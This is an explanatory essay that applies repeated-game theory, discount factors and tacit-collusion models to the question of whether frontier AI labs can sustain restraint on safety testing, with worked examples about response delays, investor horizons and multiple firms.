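# How patient frontier AI companies are: discount rates, planning horizons and the conditions for cooperation

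## Repeated games and the patience they require

In economics, patience is the weight that a person or company gives to later gains and losses compared with present ones. It matters for the safety of artificial intelligence (AI) because a company bears the costs of a careful release immediately but gets much of the return later. Frontier labs are the companies that develop the most capable general AI models. Some are independent, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, while others are part of a larger firm, such as Google DeepMind. Any of them can release a model sooner by cutting short the tests that would show whether it is dangerous.

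In July 2026 some outside evaluators reported having days instead of weeks to study a model before its release, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). But in late September OpenAI scrapped the release of a new model over safety concerns, according to the Otago Daily Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). Employees of OpenAI and Anthropic still fear that their executives will choose profits over safety, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, though an Anthropic spokesperson said the company may hold back "even when it costs us".

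A lab might do that because the law forces it to or because its staff insist. The theory of repeated games deals with a narrower reason, which is that rivals, customers and regulators can respond later to what the lab does now. This could sway even a lab that cared only about profit, but only if the lab gives enough weight to future losses. The theory gives a number for how much weight is enough.

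### The game played once

Suppose two labs each choose either to bear the cost of safety (restraint) or to skip it for a short-term gain (corner-cutting). The numbers below are one lab's profit for the period, in arbitrary units.

| | Rival holds back | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab holds back** | R = 3 | S = −1 |
| **Lab cuts corners** | T = 5 | P = 1 |

T is the temptation to cut corners, R the reward for joint restraint, P the punishment when everyone cuts corners and S the "sucker's payoff" for holding back alone. Any game with T > R > P > S is a prisoner's dilemma. Economists often also require 2R > T + S, so that the players cannot do better by taking turns exploiting each other (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016, *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*).

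If the rival holds back, the lab earns 5 by cutting corners and 3 by holding back. If the rival cuts corners, the lab earns 1 by doing the same and loses 1 by holding back. Cutting corners earns more either way, so both labs do it, and each earns 1 instead of the 3 it would earn if both held back. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Promising beforehand to hold back would not help, because a promise doesn't change the payoffs.

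People inside the labs describe the labs' position in much the same way. In 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", arguing that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one lab from slowing down alone. Axios made the comparison in a 2026 headline, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

The labs' payoffs may not have this shape. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) made the case that they do in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, when all three worked at OpenAI. They argued that safety work takes time and money, and that the company that arrives first can lock in users and secure scarce hardware, data and talent. But the paper conceded that latecomers sometimes do better, because they can copy the leader and wait for the market and the rules to settle. If that holds in AI,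 T may be only slightly higher than R, or lower, and the dilemma weakens or disappears. The paper also argued that drug companies, which gain from speed too, do not race to the bottom on safety because regulation, liability and market forces already make failures expensive. In the terms of the table, that means a lower T.

### The discount factor and the threshold

Now let the same two labs meet again and again, each able to see what the other did before. To compare a gain now with losses later, a lab needs a rate of exchange between periods. The discount factor, written δ (delta), is the value today of one unit of payoff next period. It usually lies between 0 and 1, and a higher δ means a more patient player. A unit two periods away is worth δ², a unit three periods away δ³, and a steady payoff of x in every period from now on is worth

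x + δx + δ²x + … = x / (1 − δ).

At δ = 0.5 an endless stream of one unit per period is worth 2 units today, and at δ = 0.9 it is worth 10.

A player may discount because money later is worth less than money now, or because there may be no next period. If a unit of profit next period is worth 0.9 today and the game has a 0.8 chance of lasting that long, δ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Experimenters set δ in the laboratory by choosing the chance that the game continues. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), the game ends with probability 0.2 after the fifth round and after each later one, so δ is 0.8 from then on. For an actual company, δ depends on the return its owners require, the chance that the relationship ends, the growth of the profits at stake and the delay before anyone responds.

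The simplest strategy that can support restraint is the grim trigger: hold back until someone cuts corners, then cut corners in every period for ever. Suppose the rival plays it. A lab that holds back throughout earns

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ).

A lab that cuts corners now earns T once and P in every later period:

T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ).

Restraint is at least as good when

R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ).

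Multiply both sides by (1 − δ), which is positive:

R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP.

Collect the terms in δ:

δ(T − P) ≥ T − R.

Divide by (T − P):

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The right-hand side is the critical discount factor, δ*, or simply the threshold. At δ = 0.8, restraint is worth 15 and corner-cutting 9. At δ = 0.4, restraint is worth 5 and corner-cutting about 5.7, so the lab cuts corners. At δ = 0.5, both are worth 6. Waiting until a later period to cut corners does not change the comparison, because the lab faces the same game in every period until someone cheats.

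The threat must also be one that the labs would carry out, and it is, because a lab that expects its rival to cut corners forever earns 1 per period by doing the same and loses 1 by holding back. No other strategy can sustain joint restraint below the threshold. A lab can always secure P by cutting corners itself, so no punishment can be harsher than the grim trigger. With these payoffs, if the labs' δ is under 0.5, the only equilibrium is corner-cutting in every period.

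Patient labs can deter breaches with a milder rule, under which a breach sets off a fixed number of periods of mutual corner-cutting before both return to restraint. Two periods are enough at δ = 0.8 and three at δ = 0.6, but the number needed grows without limit as δ falls towards 0.5.

### The folk theorem

This example is an instance of the folk theorem, so called because game theorists knew it before anyone published it. A player's reservation value is the lowest payoff the others can force on it when it responds as well as it can; in the labs' game this is P. A combination of payoffs is feasible if the players can produce it by some choice or mixture of actions. According to the theorem, any feasible combination that gives every player more than its reservation value can arise, as average payoffs per period, in an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game if the players discount the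 future little enough.

That version leaves open whether the punishers would carry out the punishment. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, used a threat that they would carry out, which is to return permanently to an equilibrium of the one-period game after any breach. This threat supports any outcome that all players prefer to that equilibrium. The grim trigger is one example. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, extended the result to all feasible payoffs above the players' reservation values. For two players, they proved that each such pair of payoffs can be sustained if the discount factor is above some cut-off below 1, using strategies that each player would follow after any history, including a breach. With three or more players they needed a further condition, roughly that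 the players' payoffs can vary independently, so that the group can reward those who did the punishing. Joint restraint among several labs does not depend on this condition, because Friedman's simpler threat is enough.

Some of the theorem's assumptions fit the labs better than others. One is that the game has no last period that the players know in advance. If both labs knew that the twentieth period was the last, neither could lose anything afterwards by cutting corners in it, so both would. That would leave nothing to protect in the nineteenth, so they would cut corners then too, and so on back to the first. An uncertain end doesn't cause this unravelling and only lowers δ. Fudenberg and Maskin also found that cooperation can survive a fixed end if the game is long enough and there is a small chance that the other player is "crazy" and will retaliate whether or not it benefits from doing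 so. The worry for AI is that a lab's leaders may see one decisive breakthrough ahead and nothing worth protecting after it. Askell and colleagues thought it just as possible that labs would race to stay ahead with no finishing line, but noted that very rapid progress would make the labs' situation more like a one-shot game.

Players must also see what the others did. Fudenberg and Maskin assume that players observe every past action, but much of what labs do about safety happens in private. Outside evaluators rely on access that the companies grant voluntarily, so they must "stay on their good side", as the former METR researcher Lawrence Chan told Axios. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast to advance. In the model, a lag before rivals can see a firm's internal progress makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats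 can build a larger lead before anyone reacts. Even with full access, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a lab has been careless if the line between care and carelessness is vague.

The remaining assumption, that players are patient enough, invites two misreadings. One is that there is some general level of patience at which cooperation starts. Fudenberg and Maskin proved that a cut-off exists for each combination of payoffs, and the cut-offs differ. Small changes to the labs' game move δ* a long way:

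| Case | T | R | P | δ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The game above | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.50 |
| A lead is worth more | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.60 |
| A lead is worth little | 3.5 | 3 | 1 | 0.20 |
| An all-out race is nearly as profitable as restraint | 5 | 3 | 2.5 | 0.80 |
| An all-out race leaves no profit | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0.40 |

A lab with δ = 0.55 would count as patient in the first row but impatient in the second. An estimate of a company's discount factor therefore means little without estimates of what the company would gain by cheating and lose in the race that follows.

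The theorem shows that labs above the threshold can hold back, not that they will. Permanent corner-cutting by everyone remains an equilibrium however patient the labs are, since no lab gains by being the only one to stop. Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey of experiments found that most people do not cooperate merely because an equilibrium allows it. The threshold is thus more useful for predicting failure than success, since a δ below it rules out restraint for selfish reasons but a δ above it does not ensure restraint.

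Even when δ is above the threshold δ*, whether a lab holds back depends a good deal on how much it trusts its rival. Suppose each lab chooses once and for all between the grim trigger and permanent corner-cutting. At δ = 0.8, the grim trigger earns 15 against another grim trigger and 3 against a corner-cutter, while corner-cutting earns 9 and 5. Holding back then has the higher expected payoff if the lab thinks the chance that its rival will also hold back is above one in four. At δ = 0.6, which is also above δ*, the chance has to exceed two in three. The required chance also depends on the sucker's payoff S, which does not appear in δ*. The more a lab loses by holding back alone, the more confident it must be that its rival will hold back too.

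Askell and colleagues reached a similar list of influences using a payoff table for AI companies, though without a formal model of the repeated game. In their account, companies are more likely to cooperate when joint restraint is worth more, when cheating gains them less and when a general race would be worse for them. Each of these changes lowers δ*. Their two other factors, having little to lose from being the only one to cooperate and high trust, do not change δ* but affect which equilibrium the companies end up in. They assumed that companies are driven by profit alone. They did not believe this, but made the assumption because other motives would mostly push companies towards more care.

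### Rivals and customers

A lab plays one repeated game with its rivals and another with its customers and regulators. It stands to gain mutual restraint from the first and a good reputation from the second, and it can build that reputation without any competitor's cooperation.

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) studies repeated play between AI agents and includes a game, "Lemons", that fits the customer's case. A seller earns 3 per period from a buyer who trusts it and gets good quality. It can earn 4 once by passing off bad quality, after which the buyer leaves for good and the seller earns nothing. Honest dealing is worth 3 / (1 − δ) and cheating is worth 4, so honesty earns the seller at least as much when δ is 0.25 or higher. The threshold is half as high as before because the seller gains less by cheating and loses everything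 afterwards.

One careless release can lead both customers and rivals to punish a lab. Suppose that rivals return to racing and that customers, once they learn of the release, reduce the lab's profit by a further unit in every later period. The lab's later payoffs fall from 1 to 0, and δ* drops from 0.5 to 0.4. Labs with discount factors between 0.4 and 0.5 would then hold back, even though they would be too impatient to cooperate if only their rivals punished them.

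Repeated dealings encourage careful development only if customers notice when a company is careless and object to it. Askell and colleagues argued that companies with a long enough horizon, dealing repeatedly with customers and regulators, should take the value of careful development into account, but doubted that this was enough in AI. Buyers can rarely judge how safe a complex model is. Some failures may be catastrophic, so a buyer who waits for evidence learns too late. And many of the people a model harms never bought it, so they can't respond by taking their business elsewhere.

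## What goes into an effective discount factor

A careless release hurts a lab less if customers notice after two years than if they notice after a month, even if they take away the same amount of business, because the lab enjoys the gain for longer and gives less weight to the later loss. The two-lab game leaves this out because everyone in it responds in the next period. When applying the game to a company, it is useful to set the length of a period to the response delay, Δ (capital delta), which is the time in years between cutting corners and the punishment for it. Three yearly rates change what a unit of profit is worth to the lab over that time.

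The required return, r, is the return that the company's owners or managers demand. At r = 0.15, profit a year from now is worth e^(−0.15) ≈ 0.86 of the same profit today.

The hazard, h, is the rate of any event that would stop today's conduct from affecting the company's payoff. A rate is not quite the same as a probability. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, converts a hazard of 1% a month, or 0.12 a year, into a probability of about 11% that the event happens within a year. Similarly, an annual h of 0.35 means a chance of about 30%.

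The growth of stakes, γ (gamma), is the rate at which the profits at issue between the lab and its rivals or customers grow. It works in the opposite direction, since a growing market makes later losses larger. Multiplying the three effects over the delay gives the effective discount factor:

δ = e^(−rΔ) × e^(−hΔ) × e^(γΔ) = exp(−(r + h − γ)Δ).

This δ fits into the same inequality as before. Let T, R and P be profits per year, and write ρ (rho) for r + h − γ, which must be above zero. A lab that cuts corners gains T − R a year until the punishment starts and then loses R − P a year for ever. In today's values the gain is

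(T − R)(1 − δ) / ρ

and the loss is

(R − P)δ / ρ.

The loss is at least as large as the gain when δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P), which is the same threshold δ* as before. The ρ cancels, so the rates and the delay affect this condition only through δ.

Take some illustrative rates: r = 0.15, h = 0.35 and γ = 0, so that ρ = 0.5.

| Response delay | δ | T = 5, so δ* = 0.5 | T = 21, so δ* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
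| One year | 0.61 | Restraint is possible | Restraint fails |
| Eighteen months | 0.47 | Restraint fails | Restraint fails |

With T = 5, the labs can sustain restraint if the response comes within about sixteen and a half months. The last column supposes that cutting corners alone earns 21 a year, as it might if a short lead let a lab lock in most of the market. Then δ* = (21 − 3) / (21 − 1) = 0.9, and restraint survives only if the response comes within eleven weeks. More patience would hardly help. Even with no hazard at all, the one-year factor is 0.86, which is still too low. (A lead that valuable presumably hurts the rival badly, and if S is below −15 the game still meets the condition 2R > T + S.)

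### What counts as a hazard

Adding up the chances that a lab is sold, banned or overtaken would overstate h, because an event shortens the horizon only if the lab's payoffs after it no longer depend on its conduct before it. The test is to compare two labs that are alike except that one held back and the other cut corners. The event counts in full if both labs are equally well off after it, and not at all if the careful lab is as far ahead as it would have been without the event.

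If a buyer studies a lab's record and pays less for a lab that customers and regulators distrust, the owners bear the future cost of cutting corners through the sale price, even though they will be gone when the customers leave. Such a sale adds nothing to h. A ban that closes every lab counts fully toward h, because it destroys the careful lab's reputation along with the careless lab's lead. If a ban closes only careless labs, it is a punishment and not part of h. It makes cutting corners less profitable and so lowers δ*.

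Many events remove only part of the difference between the careful and the careless lab. If such an event happens at a yearly rate λ and leaves a share φ of the difference, it adds roughly λ(1 − φ) to h. A sale with λ = 0.2 and a price that reflects three quarters of the difference adds 0.05, as much as a total ban with λ = 0.05. But the price can only reflect what the buyer finds out, so owners who sell before anyone discovers the corner-cutting escape the punishment.

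Economists apply the same reasoning to prices. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, examines firms that keep prices high without an explicit agreement because each expects a price war if it undercuts the others. Restraint on safety has the same incentive structure, although it protects customers rather than harming them. According to the report, new competitors make tacit collusion harder to sustain because their arrival destroys profits "irrespective of the past behaviour of incumbent firms".

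In its basic case, two firms sell the same product and δ* is 0.5. If there is a 20% chance each period that an outsider with a better technology drives both firms out for good, each firm needs a discount factor of at least 0.625, before adjusting for this risk, to keep cooperating. If the outsider instead takes away their profits for only one period, 0.56 is enough, because the firms' relationship resumes afterwards.

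The report also considered a breakthrough by one of the two firms, which drives the other out. Each firm has the same chance of making it, whether or not it has cheated. The winner's prize therefore adds equally to the value of cheating and of cooperating, so it cancels however large it is, and the required factor is again 0.625. So a lab that expects to win everything regardless of its past conduct has as little reason to cooperate as one that expects ruin. If cutting corners made the breakthrough more likely, the prize would no longer cancel and would add to the temptation to cheat.

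A hazard can change over time. Gan models a period of rapid progress that starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every domain. In Gan's scenario, which is an illustration and not an estimate, labs at full speed get through this period in eighteen months, with a 75% chance of a catastrophe that destroys every lab's stake. Three quarters of the accumulated hazard falls in the last three months, which implies a yearly rate of about 0.28 for the first fifteen months and about 4.2 for the last three. When h changes this fast, the formula needs the hazard accumulated over the delay in place of hΔ, and a lab's δ can fall sharply within a few months. Gan's hazard also depends on how fast the labs move, so they have some control over it.

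### Slow detection and missed detection

Suppose that cheating goes on for k periods before anyone responds, with δ now the factor for one period. A lab that cuts corners earns T for k periods and P afterwards, which is worth

[(1 − δ^k)T + δ^k P] / (1 − δ).

Holding back is worth R / (1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good when R ≥ (1 − δ^k)T + δ^k P, or

δ^k ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = δ*.

When k = 1, this is the original condition. If δ* = 0.5, a lab needs a δ of 0.71 per period when k = 2 and 0.84 when k = 4. Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same result for firms that can change their prices only once every several periods, and for firms that compete only that often.

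Slow detection therefore has the same effect as impatience. In the worked example δ is 0.88 per quarter, which looks patient. But if rivals take four quarters to respond, the figure to compare with δ* is δ⁴, or 0.61, and if they take six it is δ⁶, or 0.47. Only the product of ρ and Δ matters, so halving the delay helps as much as halving ρ. Shortening the delay may also be easier, since an inspector can do that but can't influence what investors demand.

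According to Ivaldi and colleagues, the US government has used this effect in reverse by buying vaccines in bulk to break up collusion among the makers. When contracts are few and large, a bidder gains more from undercutting its rivals, and its rivals have to wait longer to retaliate. Frontier labs would be in a similar position if they competed through rare, very large releases instead of frequent small ones.

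Labs do not know when someone will find them out, and this uncertainty makes restraint slightly easier to sustain. If discovery is equally likely at any moment and takes eighteen months on average, δ in the worked example is 0.57, compared with 0.47 for a fixed delay of eighteen months, because the chance of early discovery raises δ more than the chance of late discovery lowers it. This increase is enough to make restraint possible in the example.

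False alarms make restraint harder to sustain. In another version of Ivaldi and colleagues' model, each firm sees only its own sales, which sometimes vanish by bad luck. A firm that loses its sales can't tell whether its rival cheated, so the firms must start price wars even when nobody has cheated. If sales vanish in 20% of periods, the required δ rises from 0.5 to 0.625, and if they vanish in more than half, no amount of patience is enough. Similarly, a lab that loses customers to a rival may not know whether the rival skipped its tests or simply has a better model.

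Secrecy increases the temptation to cheat as well as delaying the punishment. Fudenberg and Koh assume that a firm earns no profit from internal capabilities until it deploys them, so a longer lag also delays the reward for cheating. In their model, the larger lead still more than makes up for the wait.

### Growing stakes

Ivaldi and colleagues show that if profits grow by a fraction g each period, the effective factor is (1 + g)δ, because a firm that cheats takes a share of today's profits but loses a share of tomorrow's larger ones. In the worked example, growth of γ = 0.3 raises the eighteen-month factor from 0.47 to 0.74, which is enough for restraint when δ* is 0.5. This holds only if the number of firms stays the same. Growing markets attract new firms, and the European Commission's guidelines treated growth as an obstacle to collusion.

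Fast growth cannot continue at a constant rate for long. In the example, ρ is zero at γ = 0.5, and above that later profits count for more than present ones, so a company's value is infinite. Fudenberg and Koh avoid infinite values by assuming that firms discount the future faster than profits grow when both race. Profits that doubled every year would be about a thousand times as large after ten years, so a γ based on a lab's recent revenue growth can apply only to the next few years.

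Whether restraint can last also depends on what the labs expect after the fast growth. Suppose the stakes grow at 0.7 a year for exactly three years and then stop growing, with r and h as before and a delay of eighteen months. After the third year δ is 0.47, so with δ* at 0.5 both labs will cut corners from then on, whatever has happened before. The end of growth acts like a known last period, and restraint unravels from there back to the present. Now suppose instead that nobody knows when growth will stop, and that it stops at a rate of one in three per year. Since the labs will cut corners afterwards in any case, the stop passes the test for a hazard and adds 0.33 to h. Then ρ is 0.5 + 0.33 − 0.7 = 0.13, δ is 0.82, and restraint can last as long as the growth does.

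### Several firms with unequal patience

There are more than two frontier labs, and each additional one makes restraint harder. In the basic model of Ivaldi and colleagues, n firms share a market equally by tacit agreement. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole market once, and the price war that follows leaves everyone with nothing. If the total profit is 1, then T = 1, R = 1/n and P = 0, so

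δ* = (1 − 1/n) / 1 = 1 − 1/n.

In a larger group, each firm has a smaller share to protect and more to take from its rivals. The last column gives the longest response delay the firms could tolerate with ρ = 0.5.

| Firms | δ* | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 16.6 months |
| 3 | 0.67 | 9.7 months |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.9 months |
| 5 | 0.80 | 5.4 months |

These figures depend on an extreme form of competition. A lab that releases a model early rarely takes every customer, which lowers δ*. But labs may also keep making money during a race, which raises it.

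The firms may also differ in patience. *Bargaining in Collusive Markets* (Andersson, 2006) gives a short derivation for two firms that works for any number n. A firm with discount factor δᵢ and market share sᵢ prefers to cooperate if sᵢ / (1 − δᵢ) ≥ 1, that is, if its share is at least 1 − δᵢ. The shares add up to 1, so cooperation is possible only if the minimum shares add up to 1 or less, which means the average discount factor must be at least 1 − 1/n. *Collusion among asymmetric firms* (Harrington, 1989) proved this for stationary arrangements, in which the firms do the same in every period. *Collusion and heterogeneity of firms* (Obara and Zincenko, 2017) extended it to all equilibria, so if the average is below the threshold, the firms compete in every period.

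Suppose three firms have discount factors of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4. Their average is 0.7, above the required 0.67. To cooperate, the firms need market shares of at least 10%, 20% and 60% respectively. These minimums add up to 90%, so cooperation is possible, but with equal shares the least patient firm would cheat. If that firm's factor fell to 0.2, it would need 80% of the market. The minimums would then add up to 110%, and no division of the market would work, even though the other two firms were as patient as before.

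Other firms can compensate an impatient firm for cooperating only if they can give it part of their market. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) models two sellers who agree on a price. In this model, each seller must reach the threshold on its own, so a patient seller can't make up for an impatient one. But the threshold is lower when the sellers agree on a more modest price. Similarly, labs that can't sustain a demanding safety standard might be able to sustain a weaker one.

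The labs are probably closer to that case than to Harrington's. Antitrust law usually forbids competitors from openly dividing a market, and customers choose their own suppliers anyway. Even cartels that negotiate often fail. Andersson cites a survey by Levenstein and Suslow in which bargaining problems ended about a quarter of cartel episodes. In Andersson's own model, an impatient firm needs a larger share before it will cooperate, but it is also more eager to settle and so accepts worse terms.

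Economists have also studied how a cartel would shift market shares over time. In Liu (2024), *Collusive Price Leadership Among Firms with Different Discount Factors*, the less patient firms start with the largest share and gradually cede it to the more patient ones. Ortner (2026), in *Leader-Driven Collusion*, finds that the path depends on whose profits the arrangement favours. If it favours a patient leader, the leader first serves the whole market at low but rising prices, and then each less patient firm gets its minimum share. With a discount factor of 0.92 for the leader and 0.9 for each of six others, the others end up with 10% each and the leader with 40%. If the arrangement favours the others, they serve the whole market at first. Among AI companies, a buy-off would have the drawback of giving the largest position to the lab that puts the least weight on the future.

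### Patience that changes over time

The analysis so far has assumed that each firm's discount factor is fixed, but interest rates move, funding dries up and returns, and leaders revise their beliefs about how long the present competition will last. Dal Bó (2002), in *Tacit Collusion under Interest Rate Fluctuations*, studied firms that share a discount factor, which changes at random each period and which they observe before setting prices. If its average is below 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of firms, they cannot collude at all. Above that level, more variation can reduce the profits they can sustain. With two firms and a factor equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 0.55, the firms can charge the full monopoly price in every period. If the factor instead ranges from 0.1 to 1, its average rises slightly to 0.55, but the firms can earn only about 78% of the monopoly profit on average.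 In impatient periods they have to settle for lower prices, because the full price would tempt them to cheat. These lower prices make future cooperation less valuable, which weakens the threat of a price war in the patient periods too.

Labs that can only hold back fully or cut corners are in a worse position. Suppose that in the earlier game, with T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, δ is 0.8 or 0.3 with equal chance each period. The average is 0.55, and a constant δ of 0.55 would be enough for restraint. But at 0.3 the labs are too impatient to hold back, so they could at best do so only in the patient periods. Valued from the next period, that is worth 2.2 units more than permanent corner-cutting. At δ = 0.8 it is worth 1.8 units today, less than the 2 units a lab gains by cheating now. The labs therefore cut corners in every period, even though their average patience is above the threshold.

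Baye and Jansen (1996), in *Repeated Games with Stochastic Discounting*, proved that when the discount factor varies randomly, the folk theorem still holds if players act before they learn its current value, but does not fully hold if they learn it first. Players who do not yet know the current value can go only by the average, so in the example above the labs could hold back. An agreement that bound the labs for a year at a time would have a similar effect, because they could not abandon it in a bad quarter.

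*Stochastic Discounting in Repeated Games* (Barlo and Ürgün, 2011) lets shocks to the discount factor accumulate, so that one bad period makes the next more likely to be bad. It also assumes that the discount factor can drift arbitrarily close to zero. The folk theorem still holds, and players who are patient at the start can cooperate. But in any equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma, runs of mutual cheating of any length will almost certainly occur eventually.

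## Investors, owners and the return they require

The formula uses a single required return, r, but a frontier lab has many owners. A venture fund, a cloud company, a foreign government and a founder may all hold shares in the same lab and want their money back at different times. Managers decide whether to skip a test, so an owner's impatience affects that decision only if it influences the managers.

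### How an owner's horizon reaches a manager

Owners influence a company's patience most directly through control. Those who elect the directors can replace a chief executive they consider too patient, while owners without votes can only sell their shares.

Managers also have to please prospective investors. A private lab raises money by selling new shares at a price that depends on what buyers can see at the time. If a lab worth $100 billion sells $10 billion of new shares, its existing owners give up 9.1% of the company. If an early release first raises the lab's value to $200 billion, they give up only 4.8%, and they keep the larger stake even if customers later turn against the release. An upcoming funding round therefore raises T, the payoff for cutting corners.

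Pay in shares makes the price matter to managers and staff personally, and how far ahead they look depends on when they can sell.

A known date of sale can be added to the model. Suppose an owner will sell τ (tau) years from now, after the punishment for a careless release has begun, and that the sale price reflects a share φ of the later losses. The gain from cutting corners is (T − R)(1 − δ) / ρ, as before. The owner bears the whole loss until the sale but only the share φ of what comes after it, so the loss is

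(R − P)[δ − (1 − φ)e^(−ρτ)] / ρ.

Restraint pays if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which gives

δ ≥ δ* + (1 − δ*)(1 − φ)e^(−ρτ).

The extra term on the right is the amount by which a planned sale raises the threshold. It is zero if buyers know everything (φ = 1) and close to zero if the sale is very far off. For example, if δ* is 0.5, the response delay is one year and the owner requires 20% a year, with no hazard or growth, then δ is 0.83. If buyers learn nothing, an owner who will sell in three years faces a threshold of 0.79 and prefers restraint. With two years to go, the threshold is 0.85 and the owner prefers to cut corners. If the price reflects half of the later losses, the two-year threshold drops to 0.67 and the owner prefers restraint again. A rival who knows the date of sale can work this out and may stop holding back before the owner does.

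### Venture funds and sovereign funds

A venture fund pools money from pension funds, universities and other investors, and usually has to return it within about ten years, sometimes with a short extension. It can do so only by selling its shares. OpenAI first took money from outside investors in 2019, so a fund that began that year would normally have to finish selling around 2029. The fund could sell its shares even if OpenAI were not on the stock market by then, because large investors also buy stakes in private labs from one another.

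Funds commonly aim to return three times the money invested. If a fund holds its investments for six years on average, that is 20% a year. Funds that invest early often look for ten times the money from each company, or 47% a year over six years, because they expect many of the companies to fail. If three companies in ten return ten times the money and the rest return nothing, the fund as a whole makes three times its money.

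As continuous rates, the two figures are 0.38 and 0.18, and the difference of 0.20 is the yearly rate at which companies fail. Because 0.38 already includes that rate, using it as r in the formula and also adding the chance of failure to h counts the failures twice.

Sovereign funds, which invest on behalf of a state, do not have to return the money by a fixed date. Several hold stakes in frontier labs, though they seldom disclose how much they paid. Singapore's GIC and the investment firm Coatue led Anthropic's $30 billion funding round in February 2026. MGX, an Abu Dhabi state investment company, has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and the Qatar Investment Authority has invested in Anthropic and xAI.

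Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that the estate of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX sold its stake of roughly 8% in Anthropic in 2024 for $884 million. The price is public because FTX was bankrupt. Mubadala, another Abu Dhabi fund, bought nearly $500 million of the stake. FTX was about as impatient as an owner can be, and it gave up shares that would now be worth many times the price. But the sale brought Anthropic no money and put no demands on its managers.

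Sovereign funds may want things besides a return, such as data centres at home or early access to models. Those aims could make them more or less tolerant of delay.

### Corporate backers

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia also have no deadline for selling their stakes. Amazon owns nearly 15% of Anthropic and Google about 14% (Dina 2026, *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading*). Microsoft took about 27% of OpenAI when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. In February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and Nvidia agreed to invest $30 billion.

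Many of these companies own shares in more than one lab, or own a lab and part of its rival, which changes their payoffs. Suppose Google's lab plays the game against Anthropic with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = −1, and Google also receives 14% of Anthropic's profit. Joint restraint is then worth 3.42 to Google and an all-out race 1.14. Cutting corners alone is worth 4.86 instead of 5, because Google shares in Anthropic's loss. Google's threshold discount factor, δ*, falls from 0.5 to 0.39. Anthropic's stays at 0.5 because it owns no part of Google.

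But the same companies sell the labs their computing power, and they sell more of it in a race. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Broadcom supplies Anthropic with equipment, offers to help finance the payments and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November 2026. Such a supplier may be patient and still prefer that every lab go faster.

These companies also report to their own shareholders every quarter. Augment cites a Fortune report that about half of Amazon's and Google's recent AI profit gains came from raising the recorded value of their Anthropic shares. Shareholders therefore see each new Anthropic valuation in the next set of results. Shares in SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, fell in June 2026 on news that OpenAI might delay its listing.

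### Public shareholders

A person who holds a share for a month may still care about the company's distant profits, because the price next month depends on what the next buyer expects. At its share price on 20 November 2026, its second day of trading, Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion, more than twenty times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors who pay that much are paying mostly for profits many years away. But they may not be able to price a risk that is visible to the company's safety staff and hidden from them.

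Most large investors will in effect hold the whole AI sector, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch*. In the two-lab game, an investor with equal stakes in both labs gets 6 per period if both hold back, 4 if one cuts corners and 2 if both do, so they want both to hold back at any discount factor. But it is hard to see how they could influence the labs. Index investors do not decide on releases, and antitrust authorities would object if a shared owner told competitors how fast to move.

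### The rates that companies use inside

In standard finance theory, a company should accept any project that earns more than its cost of capital, the return that lenders and shareholders could get elsewhere at the same risk. In practice, companies require more. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Corporate Discount Rates*, collected transcripts of listed companies' calls with analysts and investors from 2002 to 2021. Research assistants read 74,000 paragraphs and recorded each rate that managers stated explicitly.

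The managers put their cost of capital at 8.4% a year on average, but the minimum return they demanded from projects averaged 15.7%. In 2014, for example, the software company Intuit gave a cost of capital of about 9 to 9.5% and a minimum return of 15%.

Part of the gap arises because many companies leave head-office costs out of a project's forecast and require a higher return to make up for it. Among the 15% of observations in which Gormsen and Huber could be sure that the forecast included all such costs, the average required return was 11.5%. That leaves about three percentage points to explain. Some managers said on the calls that a steady, high required return protects investors from executives who like to expand the company for its own sake.

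Changes in the return investors require also take years to affect a company's internal rate. On average, the internal rate did not move within two years of a change in the company's cost of capital. After three or four years it had moved by a quarter as much as the cost of capital, and only after more than ten years by about the same amount. Since 2002 the gap between the two rates in the United States has widened by about 2.5 percentage points, mostly at companies with market power, which can turn down good projects without losing business to competitors. A boom that lowers AI companies' cost of capital may therefore do little to lower the r their managers use.

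The sample leans heavily towards large companies, and only about 1% of calls contained an internal rate. These figures don't measure any frontier lab directly, but they give a plausible range. The table converts that range into discount factors, leaving out hazard and growth.

| Yearly return required | δ, one-year delay | δ, eighteen-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 8.4% (average cost of capital) | 0.92 | 0.89 |
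| 11.5% (internal rate, all costs counted) | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 15.7% (internal rate as stated) | 0.86 | 0.80 |
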